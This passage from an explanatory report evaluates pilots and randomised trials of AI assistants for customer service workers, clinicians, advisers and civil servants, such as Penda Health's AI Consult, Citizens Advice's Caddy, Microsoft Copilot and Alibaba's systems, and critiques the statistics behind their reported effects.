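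In direct comparisons, people preferred the retrained system's replies 60.1% of the time and the original's 33.3%. Adoption also rose by 4.5%, but Zhao and colleagues do not describe a randomised comparison of adoption, so workers' growing familiarity with the assistant or a change in the mix of cases could explain part of the rise. They leave customer satisfaction and case resolution time to future work.

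In the follow-up, each of the four feedback steps took a median of one to two minutes, which would add up to about an hour a day for 11 cases. The mean was much higher, at almost 16 minutes per case, perhaps because some workers left the form open while doing something else. Airbnb reports that the workers remained about as productive as colleagues who gave no feedback, but it doesn't provide figures.

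### AI Consult at Penda Health

The main problem with Penda's first version of AI Consult was that clinicians often didn't use it or act on its advice, which grading its answers would not have revealed. After the tool launched in February 2024, Penda's quality team reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases. The team gave its feedback the top score of 5 in 64 cases, 4 in 21 and a neutral 3 in 14, and found no unsafe advice. (One record contained too little information to assess.) But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and the reviewers noted many cases in which clinicians had not acted on correct and useful advice.

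The redesigned version checks visits automatically, so Penda had to decide when each check should happen. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the next steps and found it awkward to take them back. Penda therefore moved the check to the moment when the clinician leaves a field in the record. During testing, closing one red alert triggered a check of the next, half-written section, which could produce another red alert. Red alerts for incomplete patient histories were so frequent that Penda relaxed the threshold. Clinicians also paused in case an alert was coming, until Penda added the green tick.

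Penda found these faults before launch, but another appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once. From 30 January 2025, a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics had access, while the tool ran in shadow mode for the others. Penda staff observed clinicians at every clinic during the first month and saw that feedback often arrived too late. Simultaneous requests were slowing the system, so engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

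Penda also found in the logs that the alerts were changing little at first, although its reviewers judged them to be mostly sound. It tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last check of at least one part of the record still produced a red alert. Shadow mode allowed the same calculation for clinicians who never saw the alerts. The share was initially 35–40% in both groups.

In March, Penda began a campaign to change this. Respected colleagues coached other clinicians, and Penda showed each clinician their own rate and how it compared with their peers' rates. It also coached clinicians to write notes during the visit, because some had been writing them after the patient left to collect medicines. The share left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and remained at 40% among the others.

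Ranking clinicians on this measure gives them a reason to satisfy the software as well as to help the patient. Somewhat reassuringly, independent physicians found diagnostic errors in 46.2% of visits where the final check of the diagnosis was red, compared with 20.5% where it was green. For laboratory tests and other investigations, however, the colour had no clear relation to errors. A third of visits where the final check of the treatment was green still contained a treatment error.

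The quality-improvement study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits, although the two groups in its table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from 1 March to 18 April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%) than those without it. Based on the published figures, this works out to diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits instead of 35%, and treatment errors in about 49% instead of 57%. Both results changed little when the analysis allowed for similarities between visits to the same clinician.

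Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary pilot provides. But the physicians rated the records without seeing the patients, and the tool changed how clinicians wrote those records. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A fuller note could make the same care look better. The Nigerian study also found a larger improvement when physicians only read the notes than when they had met the patients. GPT-4.1's ratings of Penda's records showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with the tool, a larger reduction than the physicians' ratings showed. Korom and colleagues suggest that the reduction may be larger because a language model had also influenced the notes.

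The study found no clear benefit in what patients reported. Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had answers from only about 39% of patients, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size. Penda later ran another randomised trial. Patients' behaviour is also an imperfect sign of quality. Those who received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

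The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Clinicians with the tool handled a median of 395 visits during the study, compared with 428 for the others. Differences in shifts could explain this gap, but clinicians without the tool may also have seen more patients because colleagues at the same clinic who had it were taking longer.

The 13% reduction in treatment errors reflects both the software and the coaching. In the first month, before the coaching began, the reduction was 4.3%, with an interval from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction. Engineers also fixed the software during that month, and clinicians gained practice, so the study can't separate the effects of coaching, fixes and practice. The intervals for the two periods overlap, so chance may also explain some of the difference. OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model ran the tool, funded the study and took part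 in the analysis.

### Advice lines, caseworkers and government offices

Citizens Advice, a network of charities in England and Wales, tested an assistant called Caddy in six local offices for four to six weeks. When an adviser enters a question about a client's problem, Caddy searches approved websites and drafts an answer. A supervisor approves or rejects the draft and can add comments before the adviser uses it. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) lists reducing demands on supervisors as one of the tool's aims.

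Stanford Justice Innovation's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that supervisors approved 80% of the drafts and that response times fell from 10 minutes to 4. Neither approval nor adoption measures accuracy, though the article treats approval as proof that an answer was correct.

In the pilot, Caddy did poorly when advisers asked vague or incomplete questions, a weakness that a test team writing its own questions could easily miss. Advisers also reported delays, and some wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor. With Caddy, supervisors did less of the research but had to check every answer. The four-minute response time includes that check but does not show how much supervisor time the pilot used or saved.

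The UK government's page on the tool, *Caddy*, reports larger benefits from a randomised trial. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely to report confidence in their advice and 1.5 times as likely to resolve a client's issue. Greater confidence is a benefit only if the advice is right. The page gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

In Los Angeles, the technology company Nava used a randomised trial and a 14-week live pilot to test a chatbot that explains benefit programme rules to caseworkers. Digital Government Hub reports that the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains on the hardest cases. The live pilot showed that use tended to decline without continuing support from the organisation, which a one-off accuracy test could not have revealed. *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot*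 (2025) describes Nava's conversations with caseworkers about why they used the chatbot and what stopped them.

The UK's Department for Business and Trade tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, with 1,000 licences from October to December 2024. Participants who returned diaries recorded how long each task took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (Department for Business and Trade, 2025) reports that 72% of these participants were satisfied with Copilot.

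The evaluators calculated the saving by subtracting the time a task took with Copilot from the time it took without it. If a person didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the evaluators counted all the time spent as a loss. This correction changed the average result for image-making tasks from a saving of 1.5 hours per task to a loss of half an hour. For data analysis, the average saving fell from 2 hours to 0.6 hours. The correction may be too harsh when an extra task was worth doing, but it accounts for work that evaluators would miss if they simply asked people how much time they saved.

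The evaluators then watched 11 people do set tasks with or without Copilot. In data analysis, the three people with Copilot took 25 minutes on average and scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy. The three without it took about 20.5 minutes and scored 2.7. Copilot users made slides faster but less accurately, and summarised reports faster and more accurately.

The Department for Business and Trade goes too far in concluding that bias in the diaries probably had little effect on the estimated savings because the observed tasks showed similar trends. The two sources disagreed on data analysis, where users reported a saving in their diaries but observers recorded a loss, and on slides, where users reported no saving but observers recorded one of almost eight minutes. With so few people observed, differences in skill could explain either result, so the observations neither confirm nor refute the diaries.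 They do show that a user can be satisfied with a poor analysis.

### Failures by cause

The pilots revealed several causes of failure, most of which have little to do with the model's score on a benchmark.

| Cause | Example | How the organisation found it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | AI Consult asked for tests that Penda's clinics didn't offer | Surveys and group discussions with clinicians |
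| Extra checking work | Checking took longer with Copilot in 30% of slide-making tasks | Diaries |
| Poor timing | AI Consult's feedback arrived too late to be useful | Watching clinicians at work |
| Ignored advice | AI Consult's red alerts at first changed little | Logs, compared with alerts hidden from other clinicians |
| Over-trust | Some Copilot users did not thoroughly check work that they would not share | Interviews |
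| Work shifted to colleagues | Caddy's answers had to wait for supervisors | Feedback from advisers |

Logs cover far more cases than anyone could watch, but they rarely show why something happened. When a visit ends with a red alert unresolved, the clinician may have never seen the alert, closed it without reading it, or read it and reasonably disagreed. Each possibility calls for a different response. Early in Penda's study, an infant with low oxygen levels died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Investigators couldn't tell whether the clinician had seen them, because red alerts were not reliably visible at that stage and the system did not yet record whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

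User ratings have similar gaps. Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, describe an assistant that answers questions from staff at the chip company NVIDIA. Over three months, users gave a thumbs-down to 495 answers, or about 2% at the usual 2,000 questions a week. The logs showed that the assistant had looked up "vacation days" in a calendar of public holidays and misread the name of an internal planning team. Developers could then fix the steps that had gone wrong, but these two types of error accounted for less than a tenth of the complaints. Shukla and colleagues note that few users give ratings, unhappy users are more likely to do so, and their comments sometimes misidentify the cause of the problem.

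Watching people work can reveal delays and workarounds that nobody reports, but it is expensive, and workers may be more careful while someone is watching. Interviews are better for finding out why people avoid a tool. In the Copilot pilot, some staff used Copilot less than they could have because they were unsure which information they were allowed to enter. Usage data alone would show that they were inactive, but not why.

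Surveys can miss the people with the most serious problems. All 36 clinicians with AI Consult who answered Penda's survey said it had improved the quality of their care, but another 21 did not answer. In the logs, the clinicians with the highest rates of visits left in red got worse again towards the end of the study, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had stopped engaging with the tool. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check whether these clinicians had answered it.

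The amount of extra work also depends on what people ask the assistant. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026), about a test at England's Department for Education, warns that an assistant won't save time on simple questions staff can answer from memory. Staff may also have to rewrite incoming questions so the assistant can handle them, and they need enough knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. An offline test that starts with a clear question and a known answer leaves out this work.

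Over-trust is the hardest of these failures to find in a pilot, because an unnoticed error looks like a success. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes two pilots of a tool that drafts letters to people with debt problems. Advisers found more than 45% of over 500 letters ready to send without changes, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. Light editing alone doesn't show that the drafts were good, so a second adviser could check some of the unchanged letters against the original conversations.

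### What makes pilots look better or worse than normal use

A pilot that relies on volunteers can overstate how useful an assistant would be to the whole staff. Suppose an assistant saves 20 minutes a day for the fifth of staff who are enthusiasts and 5 minutes for everyone else. The average saving would be 8 minutes, but a pilot in which enthusiasts gave four-fifths of the answers would report 17. In the Copilot pilot, about 70% of licence holders had volunteered, as had 82% of the people whose diaries the evaluators analysed. Volunteers were no more satisfied than people who had received a licence at random. This is only partly reassuring, because just 54 of the diaries came from the random group, and people who disliked the tool may not have returned one.

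Novelty can bias a pilot in either direction. Daily use of Copilot peaked at 50% of licence holders on 8 October 2024 and averaged 30% on working days over the pilot, although weekly use stayed at around two-thirds. At Penda, early results would have understated the later benefit, because clinicians were still learning to use the tool and engineers were still fixing it. An average over the whole pilot can hide either pattern, so reporting results week by week is more informative.

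Project teams also give pilot users more help than most workers will get later. Penda's coaching campaign may be necessary for AI Consult to work, so a clinic that installs the software without coaching should not expect the same reduction in errors. The decline in use in Los Angeles suggests that support may also have to continue after the first few months.

Short pilots reveal little about rare harms. Penda's study lasted about 11 weeks and produced 12 patient safety reports, seven from the group with AI Consult and five from the group without it. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm, and judged that alerts might have prevented or reduced harm in three cases in each group if clinicians had seen and followed them. Twelve reports are too few to show whether the tool made care safer. A pilot of four to six weeks in six advice offices, like Caddy's, could easily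 miss a serious error that occurs once in several thousand answers.

Self-reported time savings are especially uncertain because people have to estimate how long a task would have taken without the assistant. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions saved an average of 19 minutes a day. The evaluation (DWP, 2026) surveyed a comparison group as well as users and analysed the results statistically. This is better than relying on users alone, but the estimate is still based on survey answers rather than measured working time. The trial also focused on central-office staff, so it provides weaker evidence about workers who deal with the public.

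Time saved on one task may not increase the amount of work done. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that Copilot raised productivity, although it had collected little data on the question. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in the work of those who had it. Some users said they spent the saved time on more demanding work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk.

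Published pilots may also report better results than pilots in general, because organisations have little reason to publicise tools they abandon. Social Security Scotland's *AI performance evaluation and system impact* (2025) mentions a knowledge assistant for advisers that never got beyond an early trial. The agency released its report on that assistant in response to a freedom of information request. It also disclosed that it had set no formal targets for a separate tool that reads application forms. Without targets set in advance, an organisation can choose whichever measure happened to improve and call the pilot a success.

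## Field experiments in customer service

Alibaba ran a randomised experiment on each of its two systems before giving it to all workers. Experiments this large can pick up effects far too small for a pilot like Airbnb's to detect, and can reveal spillovers to chats in which nobody used the system.

### Access and use

The first experiment tested the assistant that suggests a diagnosis and a solution. Ni and colleagues analysed about 2.56 million chats from the four-week experiment and the four weeks before it. Workers with access chose when to use a suggestion, and did so in only 21.5% of their chats. Those whose earlier ratings were in the lowest fifth used suggestions in 39% of chats, compared with 18% for those in the highest fifth. Comparing chats in which workers used a suggestion with those in which they didn't would therefore partly compare lower-rated workers with higher-rated ones.

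Suppose 100 workers with equal workloads get access to an assistant, but only the 25 weakest use it. Without it, their ratings would average 2.5, while the other 75 workers average 3.5. If the assistant adds 0.2 points, its users average 2.7, still 0.8 below the non-users, so comparing the two groups makes the assistant appear harmful. A randomly chosen control group without access has the same mix of workers and averages 3.25, while the whole group with access averages 3.30. The difference of 0.05 is the effect of access, called the *intention-to-treat effect*. Dividing it by the share of workers who used the assistant, 0.25, gives the 0.2-point effect of use, called the *local average treatment effect*. It is "local" because it covers only the use that resulted from access.

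At Alibaba, access raised the average rating by 0.042 points on the five-point scale. In the ratings data, access raised use by 22.8 percentage points, so the effect of use was 0.042 ÷ 0.228, or 0.184 points. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a similar gap between the effects of access and use for office workers with Microsoft's Copilot. Access reduced the time they spent on email by 1.3 hours a week, while using Copilot in at least half the weeks reduced it by over 3.5 hours. A manager deciding whether to buy licences for everyone needs the effect of access, because it includes the licences that people hardly use.

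Dividing in this way assumes that access has no effect without use. Ni and colleagues checked this assumption by looking at workers who had access but never used the assistant. These workers identified problems no faster than the control group, so the assumption looks safe for speed. However, their ratings rose by 0.039 points relative to the control group, almost as much as in the whole group with access. That rise could be due to chance (95% interval about −0.02 to 0.10), but the check is too imprecise to show that the gain in ratings came only from use.

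### Higher ratings, same number of repeat contacts

| Measure | Effect of access | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Length of chat | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Average rating (1 to 5) | +0.042 | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Repeat contact within three days | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |

The effects of access are small. A reduction of 1.1% is about 5 seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Customers were slightly happier with the service but came back with the same problem about as often. The 95% interval for repeat contacts excludes any effect of access larger than about 0.4 percentage points in either direction.

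Ni and colleagues attribute this to Alibaba's fixed rules on what a worker may offer. A test of the model alone could have measured how often its diagnoses were right, but not whether customers returned. But someone who read the operating procedures before launch might have guessed that better diagnoses would solve few additional problems.

The assistant also changed parts of the chat that it didn't write. Workers replied 9.5% faster while identifying the problem, the stage where the suggestions appeared, and 7.7% faster when confirming at the end that the problem was solved. Customers wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief "yes" or "okay". They may have had less to explain, or workers may have settled on a diagnosis before seeing all the evidence. Repeat contacts didn't change, which suggests that any early diagnoses did little harm. Scoring suggestions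 on stored chats would miss these changes.

The experiment also provides rough live values for u and v, the shares of right and wrong suggestions that workers adopt. Workers used 22.8% of suggestions that matched the problem category they later recorded, and 19.1% of those that didn't. They barely distinguished between the two, much like the health workers in Nigeria. The true gap may be smaller, because accepting a suggestion can influence which category the worker records. Use rose over the four weeks, mainly because workers sent more suggestions unedited.

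Workers' survey answers about when they used the assistant differed from the experiment's logs. Five months after the experiment, Alibaba surveyed workers who had had access, and 67% of the 834 respondents said they tended to follow suggestions when the workload was high. In the logs, however, use fell slightly with each additional chat a worker had open. The two measures of workload aren't identical, and habits may have changed in five months, but the logs are better evidence of what workers did during the experiment.

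### Losses among the best-rated workers

Ni and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their average rating before the experiment.

| Earlier rating | Share of chats with a suggestion used | Average before, workers with access | Average during, workers with access | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
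| Third | 22% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 |
| Highest fifth | 18% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

Access to the assistant lowered the best-rated workers' ratings and raised their repeat contacts by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted how these workers moved between chats. When they used it, they spent an estimated 27% more time away from a given chat and replied 9% more slowly. The delays came later in the chat, after the assistant's part was over. Repeat contacts within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points, while later ones hardly changed, which would fit customers coming back because the worker had been slow or distracted.

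Several other explanations have little support in the data. The best-rated workers received suggestions that matched the recorded problem about as often as those other workers received, and they relied on them less. They took no longer to decide whether to use a suggestion, and had no more chats open than their counterparts in the control group. But the evidence for disruption is not strong either. The 95% interval for total time away includes zero, although the increase in the final stage is statistically significant. When these workers left a chat, they went to a new customer about half the time, as did workers in the middle fifths.

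The whole pattern also has a statistical problem called *regression to the mean*. The average worker received about 37 ratings in the four weeks before the experiment. With ratings this variable, luck alone would typically move an average of that many ratings by about 0.3 points. Some workers were therefore in the top fifth partly through luck, and their ratings would tend to fall afterwards with or without an assistant, while ratings in the bottom fifth would tend to rise.

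Random assignment solves the problem if the analysis compares top-fifth workers who have access with top-fifth workers who don't. The published regressions adjust for each worker's usual level and for each day, but list no separate adjustment for how each fifth would have changed without access. The estimates are also close to the raw changes among workers with access. In the lowest fifth, the estimate is +0.81 and the raw change is +0.80. The estimated effect of use in that fifth is 2.1 points, which is hard to believe for two lines of text near the start of a chat. The sizes of the largest gains and losses are much less certain than the average effect.

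The proposed disruption comes from workers switching between customers. If it is real, testing the model alone could not have revealed it. Even an experiment with excellent workers would miss it if they handled prepared cases one at a time.

### Supervising an AI agent

The second experiment tested the AI agent that handled standardised problems under a worker's supervision. Wang and colleagues report on 647 workers and 680,676 chats in August 2024. From 15 to 31 August, 302 workers supervised the AI agent alongside their ordinary chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Alibaba labelled chats as eligible for the AI agent in both groups, so the researchers could compare the groups separately on eligible and ineligible chats.

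| Measure | Eligible chats | Other chats | All chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | −16.8% | −1.8% | −3.2% |
| Average rating (1 to 5) | −0.412 | +0.091 | +0.055 (not significant) |
| Repeat contact within seven days | +2.3 points (not significant) | +0.2 points (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

(The percentages for length are changes in the logarithm. This makes little difference to small effects, but 16.8% is really a fall of about 15.5%.)

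The AI agent made eligible chats faster, but customers liked them less. Its effect on repeat contacts is less clear than Wang and colleagues imply by calling it limited. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 0.6 percentage points to a rise of 5.2, and a second analysis, which grouped chats by hour instead of by day, found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. A test of the AI agent alone could have measured its speed and, with human testers, some of the dislike, but not the combined result of the AI agent and the workers who took over from it.

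The rise in ratings for other chats is a spillover, since the AI agent took no part in them. Alibaba could detect it because the experiment randomized workers rather than individual chats. The effect is small per chat, but these chats made up 94% of the total, so it added about 0.086 points to the overall average, while the lower ratings of eligible chats subtracted about 0.024. The overall estimate is slightly positive, with a 95% interval from about −0.01 to 0.12. Someone who examined only the AI agent's own chats would have concluded that it lowered the service's ratings. A test of the AI agent alone could not have shown the gain either, because it would leave out the chats where the gain occurred.

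Wang and colleagues attribute the spillover to attention. Workers who were supervising left their ordinary chats less often and spent about 6 seconds (3%) less away from each one. In Ni and colleagues' data from before the first experiment, 3% less time away goes with a rating less than 0.01 points higher, so time away probably explains only a small part of the 0.091-point spillover. Pay may also have contributed. According to Wang and colleagues, workers earned a quality bonus on ordinary chats but were paid by volume for eligible ones, which would give them a reason to put ordinary customers first.

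Spillovers can also be harmful. Zhang and Narayandas, in *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, studied a meal delivery company where AI improved the mood of workers who only handled chats but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. They measured workers' self-reported mood, not customer ratings, so this result doesn't conflict with a beneficial spillover in customer ratings.

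### Early and late handovers

Workers took over about two-thirds of the AI agent's chats. One algorithm escalated a chat when the request went beyond what the AI agent could handle, which Wang and colleagues call a technical escalation. Another escalated a chat when it detected signs of frustration, which was an emotional escalation. Workers could also step in before either algorithm escalated the chat.

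Escalation was not random, so the researchers had to construct a comparison group. They estimated each chat's probability of being in the supervised group from 12 characteristics, including the type of problem, the customer's history, the worker's past results, and the sentiment and urgency of the first message. They then paired each of the AI agent's chats with a similar one that a control worker had handled alone. The table shows the average differences within these pairs.

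| How the chat ended | Share of chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (not significant) | −0.524 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |

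(The lengths are again changes in logarithms. The 40.8% is really an increase of about 50%, and the 64.6% a reduction of about 48%.)

In technical escalations, workers preserved service quality, but customers spent longer in the chat. Emotional escalations tended to come late, after frustration had built up, and had worse results on all three measures. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier handovers work better. That is plausible, but matching supports it much less strongly than random assignment would.

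The paired chats were alike at the start, but the algorithm selected emotional escalations based on what happened later. Suppose one customer in ten becomes angry whoever serves them and gives a rating of 1, while the others give 4. Even if the AI agent made no difference, its emotional escalations would have an average rating of 1. Their matched control chats would start the same way, but only a tenth of those customers would become angry, so the average would be 3.7. The comparison would therefore show a loss of 2.7 points. Some of the 0.928-point difference may have arisen this way.

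The same selection makes the results for chats without an escalation look too good. Neither the algorithms nor the worker detected a problem in these chats, yet their ratings were 0.858 points lower than those of their matched controls. If customers in each category were equally likely to give a rating, these chats account for about two-thirds of the total loss in ratings on eligible chats, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. Earlier handovers would therefore leave most of the loss unless the algorithms also detected customers who are quietly dissatisfied. Those customers returned no more often than the controls, so Wang and colleagues suspect that they disliked the AI agent's way of communicating, which human testers might have noticed before launch.

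Ratings fell by 0.524 points in chats where workers stepped in first, compared with 0.928 points in emotional escalations. Each estimate rests on fewer than 450 rated chats, and chance could explain the difference. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap in repeat contacts, but workers may have stepped in mainly where they expected to succeed. Alibaba could test timing properly by randomly varying how much frustration triggers the algorithm.

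Workers also did less after emotional escalations. They sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with 10.0 after technical ones. A language model classified them as taking the initiative in 44% of chats, compared with 58% after technical escalations, and scored them lower on seeking information and offering solutions. Their empathy scores were about the same. Wang and colleagues think the workers made less effort because they saw little chance of rescuing the chat.

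Workers took over later in emotional escalations than in technical ones, which may explain part of the difference. By a rough calculation from the averages, the AI agent had almost seven exchanges with the customer before an emotional escalation and about three before a technical one. By the later handover, the AI agent might have asked many of the necessary questions, and some customers might have been ready to leave. The records include the workers' lower activity but not their reasons for it. Whatever the cause, a test that stops when the AI agent hands over would miss the lower activity.

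### A staggered introduction in technical support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known field study of an assistant for customer service workers, had no randomised control group of this kind. It studied 5,172 workers, mostly from the Philippines, who gave technical support to small businesses in the United States. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The company introduced it gradually, mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Only two people could run training sessions and the budget limited the number of users, so workers in the same team got access at different times.

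Workers with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. Much of this gap came from selection, because the first group was already resolving 2.0 an hour before getting the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used a *difference-in-differences* comparison. They measured how much each worker changed after getting the assistant and subtracted the change over the same months among workers without it. After they also adjusted for experience, the gain was 0.30 problems an hour, or 15%.

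This method is valid only if the two groups would have changed by similar amounts without the assistant. That might not hold if managers gave early access to workers who were about to improve. An earlier trial randomly gave the assistant to about half of roughly 50 workers and produced similar results. But the researchers had no records of its control group, so they compared the chosen workers with everyone else, and the trial therefore provides only modest support.

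The gain came from shorter chats, which took 3.7 minutes less than the usual 43, and from workers handling more of them at once. Customer satisfaction and the share of problems solved hardly changed. At Alibaba, ratings rose but chats became only slightly shorter. A typical Alibaba chat took under eight minutes and followed a set procedure, while the technical support workers spent much of a chat finding the fault. Nobody could have predicted from an accuracy score which of these benefits an organisation would get.

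The least skilled fifth of workers gained 36%, while the most skilled had no significant gain. Workers with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience and no assistant. As at Alibaba, the best workers' results got slightly worse, here in the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for regression to the mean and found that resolutions per hour rose at every skill level. This is reassuring about the gains but less informative about the losses, which were in other measures.

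The assistant helped most with moderately rare problems, cutting the length of chats by 14%, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. Even new workers already knew how to solve common problems such as resetting a password. In the joint-accuracy formula, this means a high b, which leaves few mistakes for the assistant to correct. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected the model to be at its best on common problems because it had the most training data for them. A test of the model by itself would therefore probably have wrongly suggested that the assistant would help most with those problems.

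Workers also seem to have learned from the suggestions. During software outages, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. Workers who had followed few suggestions in their first month showed no such gain. Outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for the main result. Customers also became more polite, and the share of chats in which they asked to speak to a manager, initially about 6%, fell by almost a quarter. A study has to follow workers and customers over time to detect these effects.

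### How far the results carry

All of these systems are old by late 2026. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and Alibaba built its assistant in 2023 and its AI agent in 2024. A newer AI agent could probably complete many of the chats that led to technical escalations, and might sound less mechanical. The finding that repeat contacts didn't change is less likely to depend on the model, because a worker with a better diagnosis still isn't allowed to offer a larger refund.

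The two Alibaba experiments lasted four weeks and 17 days respectively, too short to show the kind of learning that appeared over several months in technical support. Even the "best" workers in the first experiment were newcomers. Both papers have authors who work for Alibaba.

The ratings are also limited because customers rated only about 15% of chats in the first experiment and 17% in the second. In the first, access to the assistant did not change how often customers gave a rating, so the comparison between groups is fair, but customers who gave no rating may have felt differently.

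Results also depend on the systems customers use before they reach a worker. In its summary of another field experiment by Zhang and Narayandas, the D3 research institute at Harvard warns that AI systems used in sequence affect one another. At Taobao, a chatbot had already dealt with some customers' problems. If the company improved that chatbot, the remaining cases might be harder and the assistant less useful, even if the assistant's model and the workers stayed the same.

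The share of chats in which workers use an assistant will vary too. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, the company a person worked for was by far the strongest predictor of how much they used Copilot. An organisation therefore shouldn't expect giving workers access to have the same effect as it did at Alibaba. It could instead multiply the effect of use by the share of chats in which it expects workers to use suggestions. If that share were half, for example, the forecast would be a gain of 0.09 points (0.184 × 0.5). This assumes the additional use would help as much as the use Alibaba's workers chose, which may be too optimistic if those workers used suggestions mainly where they helped most.

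## Randomised trials in clinics and software development

Call centres produce many ratings and repeat contacts, so Alibaba could measure small effects within weeks. Clinics see far fewer bad outcomes, and researchers have to follow patients after they leave to learn about them. Soon after Penda Health's 2025 quality study, researchers from Penda and several outside institutions followed patients this way in a randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda's clinics.

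### Treatment failure at Penda's clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients who visited 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and see patients on their own, to work with the assistant AI Consult (52) or without it (51). AI Consult ran on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o.

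The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or came to harm, for example through a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who didn't know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians judged each reported event. The researchers lost contact with fewer than 1% of patients, whereas Penda's earlier study got follow-up answers from about 39%.

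Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the assistant and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Yet the paper's main estimate leans in the assistant's favour, with an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. Without adjustment, it is

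crude odds ratio = (102 ÷ 4,591) / (94 ÷ 4,560) = 1.08

An odds ratio above 1 means failure was more common with the assistant. For an event this rare, the odds ratio almost equals the ratio of the two percentages, so 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures.

The adjusted figure comes from a model that gives each clinic and each clinician their own underlying failure rate:

log odds of failure = baseline + clinic + clinician + β × (1 with the assistant, 0 without)

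The adjusted odds ratio is e^β. It differs from the crude odds ratio because the patients seen with the assistant and those seen without it came from different mixes of clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, clinicians saw 585 patients without the assistant and 90 with it. At Zimmerman, they saw 401 without it and 1,088 with it. An invented example with two clinics shows how such an imbalance can reverse a result.

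| Clinic | Failures without the assistant | Failures with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| B | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

The assistant cuts failures by a fifth at each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher in the group with the assistant because three-quarters of the patients in that group were at clinic B, where failures are more common.

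Chance can easily produce such an imbalance with only 103 clinicians, some of whom see many more patients than others, and Agweyu and colleagues do not mention balancing the groups within clinics. Adjustment was therefore sensible, but a result that changes direction after adjustment depends heavily on the model being right. The estimates favoured the assistant at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it seems because there were about 12 failures per clinic and the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The estimates therefore agree more than they would if each clinic were analysed separately.

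### Better notes, no clear change for patients

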